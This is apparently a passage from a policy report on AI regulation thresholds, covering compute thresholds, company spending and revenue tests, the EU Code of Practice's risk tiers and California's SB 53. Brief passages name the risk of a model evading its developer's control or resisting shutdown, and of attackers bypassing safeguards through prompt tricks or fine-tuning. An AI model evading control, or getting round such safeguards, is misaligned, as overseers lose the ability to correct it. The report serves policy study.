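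Most of this fits the trend in efficiency and doesn't indicate a sudden collapse of compute as a proxy for capability. Belfield puts GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, at about 2 × 10^25 operations. With a threefold gain in efficiency each year, DeepSeek's compute would have been equivalent to about 2.3 × 10^25 operations at GPT-4's efficiency, so a model of roughly GPT-4's ability was to be expected. DeepSeek claimed to match the best models of 2024, which were better than GPT-4, so it was probably somewhat ahead of the trend. A model close to the leaders therefore fell below both thresholds. The European Commission could still have designated it under the AI Act, but an American law based only on the 10^26 threshold would have had no way to cover it.

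Google's 2023 warning about distillation, in which small models are trained to imitate large ones, soon proved justified. In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a model built on V3 that reasons at length before answering, and used about 800,000 examples prepared with it to fine-tune smaller models from other companies. One of these, a 32-billion-parameter model from Alibaba, had taken roughly 3.5 × 10^24 operations to train. DeepSeek reported that after fine-tuning it beat OpenAI's o1-mini on several tests of mathematics and coding. Even if each example had 10,000 tokens, one pass through them would have added less than a thousandth to the model's training compute. Fine-tuning typically takes less than 1% of the compute used for the original training, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026). Unlike gradual progress in algorithms, distillation is a method a developer could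 use deliberately to stay below a compute threshold.

OpenAI's release of o1 in September 2024 was a bigger problem for defenders of compute thresholds. OpenAI had used reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward, to teach the model to work through a problem before answering, and the model did better the longer it worked. This extra computation happens when someone uses the model, so a count of training operations leaves it out. OpenAI also released o1-mini, a much smaller version that beat many leading models at coding and mathematics. Ball and Ramakrishnan think SB 1047 would almost certainly not have covered o1-mini, and they report disagreement about whether it would have covered o1.

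Heim and Koessler had recommended counting only the compute used in the first and largest stage of training. Fine-tuning and similar work usually added up to about 1% of the total, and they did not expect it to let a model skip several generations of larger training runs. That advice looked dated within months. Ball and Ramakrishnan reported that by mid-2025 industry observers were putting the later stages at 10 to 20% of training compute, and that many expected the share to grow. Heim and Koessler had allowed for such a change but expected it to happen gradually.

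A model trained with less compute can be more capable than one trained with more. Epoch AI judged that OpenAI had probably trained GPT-5, released in August 2025, with less compute than GPT-4.5, which came out in February and was weaker at most things. OpenAI had put more of its effort into the later stages of training. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* had earlier defended compute as a measure on the ground that the leading language models had consistently been those trained with the most, which was no longer strictly true after GPT-5. OpenAI did not publish the compute used for either model, but both had very probably used more than 10^25 operations, so the EU's presumption would still have covered both.

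Across these cases, compute works better as a filter for the largest developers' main models than as a measure of what any one model can do. It fails most often with small or distilled models just behind the frontier, which benefit from recent advances. Many people can also afford to run these models and, if the developer publishes the weights, modify them.

### How many models will cross the thresholds

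The opposite problem is that a fixed threshold eventually covers too many models. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast that between 103 and 306 models would exceed 10^25 operations by the end of 2028, and between 45 and 148 would exceed 10^26, with more models crossing each threshold every year than the year before. They also tried a moving threshold that covers any model within a factor of ten of the largest training run so far. It would cover about 14 to 16 new models a year, a steady number that a small regulator could plan for.

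Whether 148 models above 10^26 would be too many depends on the threshold's purpose. If a regulator wants to study new abilities, most of those models will be years behind the leaders and not worth studying. If it wants to guard against dangerous abilities, the threshold should fall and cover even more models, because a model that can help a novice make a biological weapon doesn't become safer when better models exist, and by 2028 developers will be able to build an equally capable one with less compute. SB 1047's early drafts took the second view, while the EU's capability standard is closer to the first. Much of the dispute over whether compute thresholds are too high or too low comes from confusing the two purposes.

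Counting compute also becomes harder as training changes. Ball and Ramakrishnan raise some questions that the European Commission answered in its guidelines that same month, such as whether to include failed attempts, and others that remain difficult. If a model keeps learning after release, counting all of its training would eventually push almost any popular model over the threshold. A developer might also use a covered model to find a much more efficient design, then use that design to train a new model with compute below the threshold. Exempting the new model would be odd, but covering it would require tracing where each idea came from. American states might also answer these questions differently, so that the same model was covered in one state and exempt in another.

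*Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) argues that the appeal of compute as a basis for regulation always depended on one way of building models. When progress came mainly from ever larger training runs, developers needed scarce chips and energy that governments could track, and regulators could roughly predict what each new model would be like. Rules based on compute also assumed that only a few very rich companies could take part, and it may be easier to identify those companies directly.

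### Testing the company instead

Ball and Ramakrishnan's 2025 paper offers sample wording that would cover any person or company that spent more than $1 billion on research and development for advanced general-purpose AI in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. They give the figure only as an illustration, and say that legislators could choose another or count only spending on compute. Ball, who co-wrote the paper before joining the White House's science office, had earlier criticised compute thresholds in Hyperdimensional's *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective*, where he argued that researchers were publishing small improvements in efficiency almost every week and that some of them compound.

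Some proponents of regulating AI companies rather than individual models compare AI to finance. American law regulates new drugs product by product, because developing a drug takes years and a finished pill doesn't change after it leaves the factory. Many financial rules instead apply to institutions, often according to their size, because a failure in a bank's procedures can turn a safe product into a dangerous one overnight. AI developers keep retraining their models, combining them and connecting them to new tools, so a law about models has to define when a changed model becomes a new one. A law about companies could instead require a report every few months on any dangerous abilities the company has found.

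A company-based law can also cover dangers that no single model presents. Ball and Ramakrishnan describe a developer with two models, one that is very capable of acting on its own but has no secret knowledge of biology, and a much weaker one that has such knowledge. Together they might be far more dangerous than either alone. Ball and Ramakrishnan also mention a developer that lets a foreign government steal a powerful new algorithm, or that fails to notice an employee sabotaging its safety systems. The theft could matter a great deal even if the company hadn't yet trained a model with the algorithm.

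Basing coverage on a company's AI spending has the practical advantage of stability. By the paper's count, only five to ten American companies were working at the frontier, and that group changes more slowly than the models do. Legislators with no technical training can follow which companies spend billions on AI, and start-ups can check in their own accounts that a high spending threshold exempts them. Because a developer can't leave the law by making one model more efficient, o1-mini and GPT-5 would raise no question of coverage.

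Companies might try to stay under the threshold by splitting their spending among subsidiaries. The paper argues that courts and regulators already know how to treat related companies as one, in banking and labour law for example, and that evasion would be conspicuous among so few firms. Its definition of spending is less clear than the paper suggests, because a large technology company would have to decide which of its engineers work on general-purpose AI. But that decision would matter only for companies near the $1 billion threshold, and the biggest developers would be far above it on any reasonable count.

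Whether a law measures company size by spending or revenue affects which developers it covers. Revenue is easier to audit, but it measures only sales. Safe Superintelligence, a start-up founded by OpenAI's former chief scientist, had raised about $3 billion by the spring of 2025 without releasing a product. A revenue test would have exempted it however dangerous its research became, while a spending test could have covered it once it spent the money. A revenue test might also cover a large company that trains one modest model, unless the law adds a condition about the model itself.

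The expert group that Newsom convened after his veto was more doubtful about company size. In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, published that June, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) compared thresholds based on the developer, the cost of making a model, the model's performance and its effects in use. They considered generic thresholds based on the developer generally undesirable in the industry as it stood. They preferred training compute to other measures of cost, but in most cases would combine it with something else. Their disagreement with Ball and Ramakrishnan is narrower than it looks, because R&D spending on general-purpose AI at least measures the activity in question. A generic measure such as the number of employees has little to do with AI, since a small laboratory can build a leading model.

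Neither side has a good answer for dangerous models built cheaply. DeepSeek put the cost of V3's final training run at about $5.6 million, not counting earlier research. Ball and Ramakrishnan admit that a law like theirs may be inadequate if models well behind the frontier become able to help many people make biological weapons. They argue that the leading companies would still need special rules, because new dangers are likely to appear at those companies first, and that society would also have to invest heavily in defences. This division is reasonable, but it means giving up the idea of covering every dangerous model with one test.

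They also suggest a compromise that keeps compute. A law could use a compute threshold to find developers and then regulate everything those developers do, including their security and their smaller models. Or it could require both a model trained with 10^26 operations and a certain level of spending, which would narrow the law's coverage, as the cost condition did in SB 1047. Requiring only one of the two would cover more developers, including some that can do without large training runs, but small firms would then have to check both numbers to be sure they were exempt.

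## The EU Code of Practice, 2024–2025: capability tiers above the compute line

In early 2024 only a few companies had a safety-level scheme. That changed after a summit in Seoul in May, where 16 AI companies promised to publish safety frameworks with thresholds for severe risk. In July 2025 the European Commission published a Code of Practice with much the same commitments for companies whose models fall into the AI Act's systemic-risk class. Models mostly enter that class by exceeding a compute threshold. Under the Code, each company defines tiers within the class based on what its models can do.

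### The promise in Seoul

The companies included Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon from the United States, Mistral from France, Samsung and Naver from South Korea, and Zhipu from China. According to the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), each agreed to

- set thresholds at which a model's severe risks would be intolerable unless the company reduced them;
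- explain how it would choose safeguards to keep the risks within those thresholds;
- continue developing and releasing a model only if the remaining risk stayed below them; and
- "in the extreme", not develop or release the model at all.

The organisations that made the Seoul commitments in 2024 had until the next summit, in France in early 2025, to publish their frameworks. The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) records that more organisations had joined by February 2025.

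Thresholds, matching safeguards and a promise to stop are also the main parts of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP). The RSP was probably one of the sources for the Seoul commitments, because the British government, which announced them with South Korea, had received Anthropic's account of the policy the previous October. However, the Seoul text cites no sources, and OpenAI also had its own scheme by then.

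The companies kept more freedom than the RSP gave Anthropic. They could base a threshold on a model's capabilities, its estimated risk, the safeguards in place or how people would use it. They only had to make it possible to assess whether a model had crossed the threshold. Governments could advise "as appropriate" but had no power to punish a company that broke its commitments.

### What goes into a framework

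The AI Act leaves open which test results call for which safeguards. The Code's Safety and Security chapter fills some of this gap. The final text, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, has ten commitments, and the first is to write a Safety and Security Framework. In it, a company must set out

- when it will run quick tests between full assessments;
- its risk tiers, with reasons for choosing them;
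- in outline, the safeguards it would need once a model reaches each tier;
- when it expects one of its models to pass the highest tier that any of them has reached so far; and
- who in the company is responsible for each risk, and whether governments or other outsiders have a say in its decisions.

The company must approve the framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission about a model, and at least two weeks before releasing the model. Since companies are supposed to notify the Commission as soon as they know a model will exceed the compute threshold, many frameworks should be ready early in training. The AI Office receives an unredacted copy.

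The Code gives input proxies a small role. It suggests training compute and elapsed time as possible triggers for the quick tests, much as Anthropic used effective compute to schedule its full assessments. Regardless of these triggers, a company must run a full assessment before release.

### Four risks and their tiers

Every signatory must assess four risks:

- **Weapons:** the model makes chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks or accidents easier or more damaging.
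- **Loss of control:** people can no longer reliably direct, change or shut down the model.
- **Cyber offence:** the model enables sophisticated cyberattacks on a large scale.
- **Harmful manipulation:** the model helps someone distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or powerful decision-makers.

A signatory must also look for other systemic risks, including risks to fundamental rights.

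For each of the four risks, the company must define "systemic risk tiers" in terms of model capabilities. It may add other measures, such as a model's propensities (what it tends to do) or an estimate of the risk. The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must be higher than any the model has reached. For other risks, the company may use different criteria if tiers aren't suitable.

The Code is stricter than the RSP about defining tiers before models reach them. Four months after Anthropic dropped its commitment to define safety levels in advance, the Code required developers to define, for each risk it named, a tier that their models had not yet reached. Version 2.2 of the RSP met this rule for weapons, because its CBRN-4 threshold was higher than the one Anthropic could not rule out for Claude Opus 4. But it had no threshold for cyberattacks or manipulation, so it could not be a complete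 framework under the Code.

Manipulation may be the hardest of the four risks to measure, as persuasion would have been in Altman's licensing proposal. The Code's drafters limited it to strategic distortion on a large scale or at high stakes, and left each company to decide how to measure it.

### Deciding whether to proceed

To find out which tier a model has reached, a company builds scenarios of how harm might occur and tests the model. Its testers must be at least as good at drawing out the model's abilities as the people who might misuse it. The company then estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be, which it may express in numbers or as a grade such as "moderate".

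The company must also leave a safety margin for abilities that its tests missed, improvements after testing and safeguards that may fail. It may continue developing, selling or using the model only if it finds the risks acceptable. Otherwise it must add safeguards and reassess the model, and meanwhile withhold, restrict or recall it as necessary.

The rule covers development as well as release, so it is closer to Anthropic's promise to pause than the final version of California's SB 1047 was. However, reaching a tier does not automatically make a model unacceptable. The company decides how its tiers affect acceptability and has to justify its method.

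Safeguards against misuse must withstand deliberate attempts to get around them, such as tricking the model with prompts or training it not to refuse. To protect the model's weights, a company sets a "security goal" that names the attackers it expects to stop. These must include outside groups about as capable as ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on one operation. They must also include hostile insiders, among them senior researchers. Anthropic had moved in the opposite direction two months earlier, when it stopped requiring its ASL-3 security to withstand some insiders.

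Some models in the class have lighter duties because of what they can't do. A model less capable than one whose weights anyone can download is exempt from the security commitment, since a thief would gain little by stealing it. A company can also treat a model as "similarly safe or safer" if

- it scores no higher than a reference model on tests of general ability and of the risk in question;
- the company foresees no materially different way for it to cause harm; and
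- nothing else suggests that it is materially more dangerous.

The reference model must count as safe, for instance because a full assessment found its risks acceptable. A comparably safe model doesn't need testing by outside evaluators. SB 1047's early drafts had a similar exemption, but it raised the problem of judging a model before training. Under the Code, the company makes the comparison after training, when it has a model to test.

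### Biological weapons, from test to safeguard

Suppose a company borrows Anthropic's two weapons thresholds, CBRN-3 and CBRN-4, as its lower and upper tiers. It defines the lower tier by the results of a trial like the one Anthropic ran for Claude Opus 4, and sets the cutoff at an uplift of 2.8 times, the most Anthropic considered acceptable.

The company tests a version of the model without safeguards. Under the Code, 20 business days is enough time for most such evaluations. The company must also bring in qualified outside evaluators unless it looks for them in good time and finds none. The uplift is 2.53 times, the same as Opus 4's.

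That is below 2.8, but the company has to apply its safety margin. If it counts any result within 20% of the tier as reaching it, the threshold falls to 2.24 and the model has reached the lower tier. This margin may be too small, because in a trial as rough as Anthropic's the true uplift could be about twice the measured one. A margin wide enough to cover that would lower the threshold to about 1.3, and Claude Sonnet 4, at 1.70, would also have reached the tier.

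The company now applies the safeguards that its framework lists for the lower tier, perhaps classifiers and stronger security like those Anthropic used at ASL-3. It attacks the classifiers to see how often they fail and repeats the assessment with the safeguards in place. If it finds the remaining risk acceptable, it can release the model.

Publishing the weights would make the decision much harder, because anyone who downloads a model can remove its classifiers. Companies that follow the Code must take their release plans into account, so this company would need safeguards that survive further training, or it would have to keep the weights private.

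When the company releases the model, it sends the AI Office a report justifying the decision and listing the conditions that would invalidate the justification, such as a reliable new way to bypass the classifiers. The report must include at least five randomly chosen examples from each relevant test, so that officials can see some of what the testers saw. The company must normally update the report every six months if the model is among its most capable.

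None of the numbers in this example comes from the Code. Another company could set its tier at an uplift of 5 times, apply the same 20% margin and conclude that an identical model, at 2.53, was well below the resulting line of 4. The AI Office could question the reasoning, but the Code contains no official number it could cite.

### From the first draft to the last

The AI Office appointed independent experts to write the Code, and they published three drafts before the final version. The European Commission's *Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2024) dates the first to 14 November 2024 and the second to 19 December.

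The first draft of the code already included tiers, though only in outline. It asked companies to map dangerous capabilities and address indicators of systemic risk "and their severity", according to A&O Shearman's *European Commission publishes first draft of GPAI code of practice*. Akin Gump's *EU AI Act in Action* (2024) notes that the drafters invited comments on how cybersecurity standards should depend on "tiers of severity".

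The *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* contains an early form of the relief for similarly safe models, under which companies may need fewer measures for a model if they have good reason to expect it to have the same capabilities and tendencies as models already in safe use. It also attaches performance indicators to the commitments, but the drafters removed the indicators in the next version.

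In the *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, published in March 2025, the chairs and vice-chairs of the working groups set out the principles behind the draft (Oliver, Peukert, Samwald and colleagues, 2025). Duties should be stricter in higher risk tiers, and the Code should avoid "unnecessary use of proxy terms or metrics" because companies find ways around them. The drafters could not remove the compute threshold, because it is in the Act, but they could keep proxies like it from determining which safeguards a model needs.

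The third draft also asked companies to divide risks into acceptable and unacceptable tiers, according to LexisNexis. The final text drops this division, which is the clearest softening in the Code's treatment of tiers. A company now explains how it will use its tiers, and could in principle find a model acceptable in any of them if the safeguards are good enough.

The commitment on deciding whether to proceed changed in the other direction. In the third draft, companies committed to letting the comparison with the criteria "inform" that decision. In the final version, they commit to basing it on whether the risks are acceptable.

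The list of named risks was also contentious. The civil liberties group CDT objected in *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) that the drafters had left discrimination and privacy out of the risks that every company must assess, although the Act's definition of systemic risk includes harm to fundamental rights. The final text still names only four risks. Capability tiers may suit discrimination and privacy harms less well, since a model can discriminate without being especially capable.

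### Where the drafters found their ideas

Oliver and colleagues acknowledged "industry best practice" as a source, along with research, providers' experience and international approaches. They also held workshops with providers. They did not single out Anthropic or any other company, so they acknowledged borrowing only from developers in general.

The AI Act required the Code's drafters to take account of international approaches, and the Seoul commitments are a likely example. Both the commitments and the Code call for companies to explain whether and how governments and other outsiders take part in their decisions. This provision is unusual enough to suggest that the drafters had read the commitments closely. The companies in Seoul had also agreed to thresholds that somebody could check, and the Code requires measurable tiers.

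Some ideas also reached the Code through the people who worked on it. Markus Anderljung, a vice-chair of the group on governance, was the lead author of *Frontier AI Regulation* in 2023 and a co-author of *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* in 2024. The Act's compute threshold and the Code's capability tiers together roughly match what the two papers proposed.

Developers' practices also continue to shape what the final text requires. A framework must be "state-of-the-art", which the Code defines as going beyond best practice. Best practice means whatever providers of these models accept as the best methods at the time. If several companies adopt a better test for weapons knowledge, the others should have to keep up. As with the comparable duty in SB 1047's early drafts, it may be hard to tell what counts as best practice. The standard could also fall if all the companies relaxed their methods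 together.

### METR's example

METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* is a template written for an imaginary developer. It draws mainly on the Code and secondarily on "Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies", which describes what companies' policies have in common. METR published versions in August and November 2025.

The August version includes a worked example of a tier for cyberattacks. A model reaches this tier when it could carry out damaging attacks on its own at no greater cost than human experts. METR's test for this is whether the model can solve, half the time, challenges that take a typical expert eight hours. Before developing such a model, the company must have security that stops most malicious attackers from stealing the weights. Before releasing it, the company must check the identity of customers who want its advanced hacking abilities.

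| | Anthropic's RSP, version 2.2 | The Code | METR's example |
|---|---|---|---|
| When to test | After a fourfold rise in effective compute, or six months of improvements | At points the company chooses, and fully before release | Quick tests at each doubling of effective compute and at other points, and fully before release |
| Thresholds | Four, for weapons and AI research | At least one unreached tier for each named risk | A cyber tier based on eight-hour challenges, among others |
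| Security | Depends on the threshold reached | Must at least address capable outside groups and insiders | Must stop most malicious attackers before work on a model at the cyber tier |
| If safeguards aren't ready | Interim measures, then withdrawal or deletion | No further development, sale or use until the risk is acceptable | The same as the Code |

METR wrote its template after the Code and partly to fit it, so the match can't prove that the drafters copied anybody. It does show that a company with a scheme like the RSP could keep the basic design and would mostly have to add risks, outside evaluators and reports to the AI Office. METR warns that the Code doesn't prescribe the template's tiers and that the template's safeguards might not be sufficient for them. In November, METR added that it did not believe the template would reduce risks to acceptable levels.

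### Signatories and legal force

By 30 July 2025, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, Mistral and Anthropic had committed to signing the Code and Meta had refused, according to *General-Purpose AI Code Of Practice (Working Groups 2, 3)*, a web page about the Code's drafting. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter and has to meet the Act's copyright and transparency duties another way. Meta and xAI had both joined the Seoul commitments, so Meta had already promised to set its own thresholds when it declined to define them under the Code.

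A company that refuses to sign the Code is still bound by the Act. Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that providers may show compliance by other suitable methods, and Meta would have to do so for any model in the systemic-risk class. The third draft states that even following the Code is not conclusive evidence of compliance, and that the Code may serve only until Europe adopts a formal technical standard.

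The tiers therefore have indirect force. If a signatory ignores a tier that its model has reached, the legal question is whether it has breached its duty under the Act to mitigate systemic risk, and its own framework would be strong evidence that it has. A company can still rewrite its tiers, as Anthropic could rewrite the RSP, but it must record how and why, keep the framework state-of-the-art and give the AI Office the new version.

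These tiers are all within the Act's single class, so a company whose model reaches a higher tier doesn't change legal category or take on new statutory duties. Two companies with equally dangerous models may place them in different tiers. Company size makes little difference, except that small companies may give less detail in their reports and ask the AI Office for help.

The drafters were concerned that the compute threshold would cover too many models. In a statement published with the final text and reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, the chairs and vice-chairs responsible for the chapter said they had assumed it would apply to only about 5 to 15 companies. They warned that hundreds of models might exceed 10^25 operations within a few years, many of them far from the most advanced. They urged the Commission to update the threshold, give companies a quick and reliable way to contest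 the presumption, and explore thresholds based on capability. They also wanted the AI Office's safety unit to have 100 people, but a year later the unit that evaluates models had 36.

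## California's SB 53, 2025: developers must write their own thresholds

Governor Newsom signed SB 53, Senator Scott Wiener's second bill on the most advanced AI models, on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after vetoing SB 1047. Wiener had dropped most of what developers disliked in the earlier bill, including the ban on releasing unreasonably dangerous models. SB 53 instead requires the largest developers to publish a document explaining how they set capability thresholds and what they do when a model reaches them, and to comply with it.

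### Compute first, then revenue

The enacted text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), applies to "frontier developers", companies that have trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations. Each of them must

- publish basic facts about a new model when releasing it, such as its intended uses and any restrictions on them;
- report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, and alert the authorities within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury;
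- make no materially false statements about catastrophic risk; and
- not silence or punish safety staff who report serious dangers.

A frontier developer becomes a "large frontier developer" if it and companies under common control had combined revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. It must then publish and follow a safety framework, which the law calls a "frontier AI framework". When it releases a model, it must also publish summaries of its risk assessments. It must send the state a summary of the risks from models it uses internally, normally every three months.

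Revenue therefore determines when a developer moves from the basic duties to the heavier ones. A company that trains a model with 2 × 10^26 operations and earns $400 million a year has only the basic duties, however dangerous the model is. If it earns $600 million the next year, it takes on the heavier duties the following January, even if the model has not changed.

This works badly for a laboratory with no product, such as Safe Superintelligence in early 2025. Developers must publish the basic report only when they release a model, so a company that trained an enormous model and used it only internally would not have to publish anything about it, though it would still have to report serious incidents.

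SB 53's compute count includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so it suits recent training methods better than the narrower count that Heim and Koessler had recommended. It leaves out computation that happens when people use a model. Unlike SB 1047, SB 53 has no numerical rule for companies that modify someone else's model. Its definition of a developer seems to require that the company itself used more than 10^26 operations, which would exempt nearly everyone who fine-tunes an existing model.

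In *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law*, Singer and Phillips-Robins (2025) reported outside estimates that only a few models, including recent ones from OpenAI and xAI, exceeded SB 53's compute threshold in October 2025. They expected other leading developers to cross it soon.

### What the framework must say about thresholds

The dangerous abilities appear in the law's definition of catastrophic risk. This is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident in which it

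- gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carries out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, with no meaningful human oversight; or
- evades the control of its developer or user.

President Biden's 2023 executive order used a similar description to help define which models it covered. SB 53 uses the description to specify what companies already covered by the law have to assess.

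Large developers must describe in their frameworks how they define and assess the thresholds they use to tell whether a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk. Under the law, these "may include multiple-tiered thresholds", so tiers are optional. A company could adopt Anthropic's two weapons thresholds, CBRN-3 and CBRN-4, or set a single threshold for weapons. The EU's Code of Practice, by contrast, requires tiers for each named risk.

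The company must describe how it applies safeguards based on its assessments, and how it reviews those safeguards when deciding whether to release a model or use it extensively internally. It must also describe its approach to outside evaluators, the security of unreleased model weights, incidents and internal governance. The law does not specify a test, a passing score or a safeguard, and it does not require the company to stop if its assessment results are bad.

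### July 2025: two amendments at once

The version of the bill dated 8 July 2025 did not include the capability thresholds or the revenue test. It required any developer with a model above 10^26 operations to publish a protocol on its tests and safeguards. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), a staff analysis for a hearing on 16 July, records that Wiener agreed to add the thresholds and the revenue test.

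On thresholds, the committee's staff relied on two developers' reports, which Newsom's expert group had quoted. Google had said its Gemini 2.5 Pro had passed an early-warning threshold, so a version released in the next few months might be able to help significantly with high-impact cyberattacks. OpenAI had said its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats. The staff noticed that both companies used thresholds to describe danger, while the bill addressed only tests and safeguards.

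The staff called such thresholds "ubiquitous" in the industry. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, had likewise found in its *Issue Brief on Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) that capability thresholds were the most common type in developers' frameworks, and considered them more directly linked to risk than compute. The staff also hoped that outside experts would test models against the published thresholds and check what developers reported, which requires thresholds precise enough for an outsider to apply.

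The revenue test also came from a developer. The staff took its $100 million figure from a transparency proposal that Anthropic had published nine days before the hearing. This is Anthropic's best-documented contribution to the bill, though the company's own Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) has no test based on developer size.

The staff's aim of sparing small start-ups explains the revenue test better than their other stated reason, which was to respond to the expert group. The group had said that compute works best as an initial filter. But adding a second condition can only reduce the number of developers a law covers, so it doesn't extend the law to dangerous models trained with less compute. The group had also cautioned against generic tests of company size.

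### September 2025: $500 million and fewer commitments

The Assembly amended the bill again on 5 September, according to the California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis prepared for the final Senate vote. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's next analysis, the September edition of *SB 53* (2025), lists the increase from $100 million to $500 million among several changes made "to address opposition concerns". It gives no separate reason for the new figure.

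In public, business groups made a different objection. The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology associations wrote that the bill should focus on "model risk, not developer size", because small companies can build dangerous models too. Their example was DeepSeek, whose V3 model fell far below the compute threshold. The law would have missed V3 even without a revenue test, so the example is an argument against the compute threshold.

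Legislators raised the figure and also changed which companies had duties. In July, no duty applied unless a company met both tests, but in September legislators extended some duties to every developer above the compute threshold. The changes helped some companies and burdened others.

| Company | After the July amendments | As enacted |
|---|---|---|
| Model trained with 2 × 10^26 FLOP, revenue of $50 million | No duties | Basic duties |
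| Same model, revenue of $300 million | All duties | Basic duties |
| Same model, revenue of $2 billion | All duties | All duties |
| Largest model trained with 5 × 10^25 FLOP, revenue of $2 billion | No duties | No duties |

The law's fines apply only to large developers, so the basic duties are weaker than they look. Employees of smaller developers can still sue over retaliation.

Legislators also removed smaller models from the bill. The July version would have required a company with one model above 10^26 operations to cover all its general-purpose models in its protocol, or explain why it had left some out as harmless. This was close to Ball and Ramakrishnan's compromise of using compute to identify developers and then regulating everything they do. The enacted law requires a framework only for models above 10^26 operations, so a large company could distil a very capable small model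 from its best one and leave the small model out of the framework.

The September amendments weakened the rules on thresholds as well.

| | July amendments | As enacted |
|---|---|---|
| Detail in the framework | "Specific detail" | How the developer "approaches" each subject |
| Response to a threshold | State in advance what the company will do at each one | Describe how safeguards follow from assessments |
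| A model's first crossing of a threshold | Report to the Attorney General within 15 days | No separate report |
| On release | Say whether the model has reached a threshold, and explain the decision to release it | Summarise the risk assessments and their results |
| Independent audit | Every year from 2030 | None |

SB 53's most important omission is a requirement that developers state in advance how they will respond when a model reaches a threshold, which gave Anthropic's levels their force. A developer can include such a plan in its framework, but under the enacted text it can probably instead describe a process for choosing safeguards after it sees the test results.

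The July text would also have required developers to tell the authorities whenever a model crossed a risk threshold, as British guidance had recommended in 2023. Under the enacted law, California may not learn of a crossing until the company releases the model or sends its next summary about internal use.

The definition of cyber risk also narrowed. The July text included a model's ability to "conduct or assist in" a cyberattack, but the final definition covers only attacks that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight. Google's threshold, which the committee's staff had cited as an example, covers models that help with attacks. Google can keep it, but the law no longer clearly requires a threshold for a model that helps human hackers cause a billion dollars of damage.

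The Senate accepted the amended bill by 29 votes to 8 on 13 September, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025).

### What legislators took from developers

The evidence of borrowing is stronger for SB 53 than for any earlier law or bill described here, because the drafters acknowledged it repeatedly. In *What They Are Saying*, a press release issued while the bill awaited Newsom's signature, Senator Scott Wiener named Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic as companies that had made voluntary commitments to test their models and establish safety protocols. The release then says that "SB 53 codifies these voluntary commitments". The statute similarly finds that major developers had already made it an industry best practice to create, use and publish safety frameworks, but that not all of them reported consistently or fully enough.

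Anthropic endorsed the bill on 8 September, three days after the amendments. It said the bill's requirements would "formalize practices" that Anthropic and many other developers already followed, and gave its own RSP as the first example (Anthropic, 2025). Anthropic had an interest in a law that made its competitors do what it was already doing, but the text of the law supports Anthropic's description.

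These statements show that SB 53 draws on the policies of developers as a group. None identifies Anthropic's policy as the model, and the committee's staff took their examples of thresholds from Google and OpenAI.

To see how much legislators took, it helps to compare the law with METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, which describes what developers' schemes have in common. The schemes include thresholds for dangerous capabilities, tests for whether a model is approaching them, protection for model weights, and safeguards against misuse. SB 53 requires a large developer to address each of these subjects. The schemes also set conditions for halting development and release when safeguards are inadequate, and SB 53 has no equivalent. It also omits

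- fixed levels like ASL-2 and ASL-3, which would let the public compare companies' models;
- safeguards that a company must adopt at a given level; and
- any duty to pause training or delay a release.

Wiener's claim is therefore only partly right, because SB 53 does not require companies to promise to stop, as the four he named did in Seoul. A company that includes such a promise in its framework must keep it, but a framework without one also complies with the law.

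### Companies setting their own bar

A company that writes its own thresholds can choose ones its models will not reach, or word them so loosely that nobody can tell whether a model has reached them. Participants in the expert survey and public consultation for *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025) generally agreed that neither AI companies nor governments should set thresholds alone. In July, the Assembly committee's staff had made a related point about checking compliance, writing that a teacher would not let students grade their own exams. The staff's solution was an independent audit, which legislators dropped from the bill in September.

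Singer and Phillips-Robins give the usual reply that the law does not tell a company what standards or methods to adopt, but does require it to follow the ones it puts in its framework. Singer was a lead writer of the report by Newsom's expert group, so he is not a neutral judge of a law based on it, but he is right about the text. California's Attorney General can seek up to $1 million for each violation. The company also must not make materially false statements about its compliance, and safety staff can report violations to the Attorney General without losing their jobs.

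Publication also lets researchers, journalists and competitors compare frameworks and criticise weak ones. Wiener pointed out that companies submit their plans privately to a government agency under the EU's AI Act, while California requires less detail but makes the plans public. Anthropic also argued that without a law, developers might be tempted to cut back their safety and disclosure programmes to compete.

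This reply covers a company that breaks its promises, but not one that promises little. Suppose one developer's framework says it will add classifiers to any model that more than doubles a novice's score in a weapons-planning trial. Another's says it will consider appropriate safeguards when its tests suggest a material increase in risk. Both then release a model that triples the score, without adding classifiers. The first developer has broken its framework, but the second can say it considered the matter and found its existing safeguards sufficient. The Attorney General would struggle to prove otherwise, so the law gives developers a reason to prefer the vaguer wording.

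The July text offered more protection against vague thresholds because it required developers to give specific detail and auditors to check whether a protocol was clear enough to support meaningful conclusions. Even without those requirements, a company with an established scheme would find it embarrassing to replace precise thresholds with vague ones, and would have to publicly explain the change.

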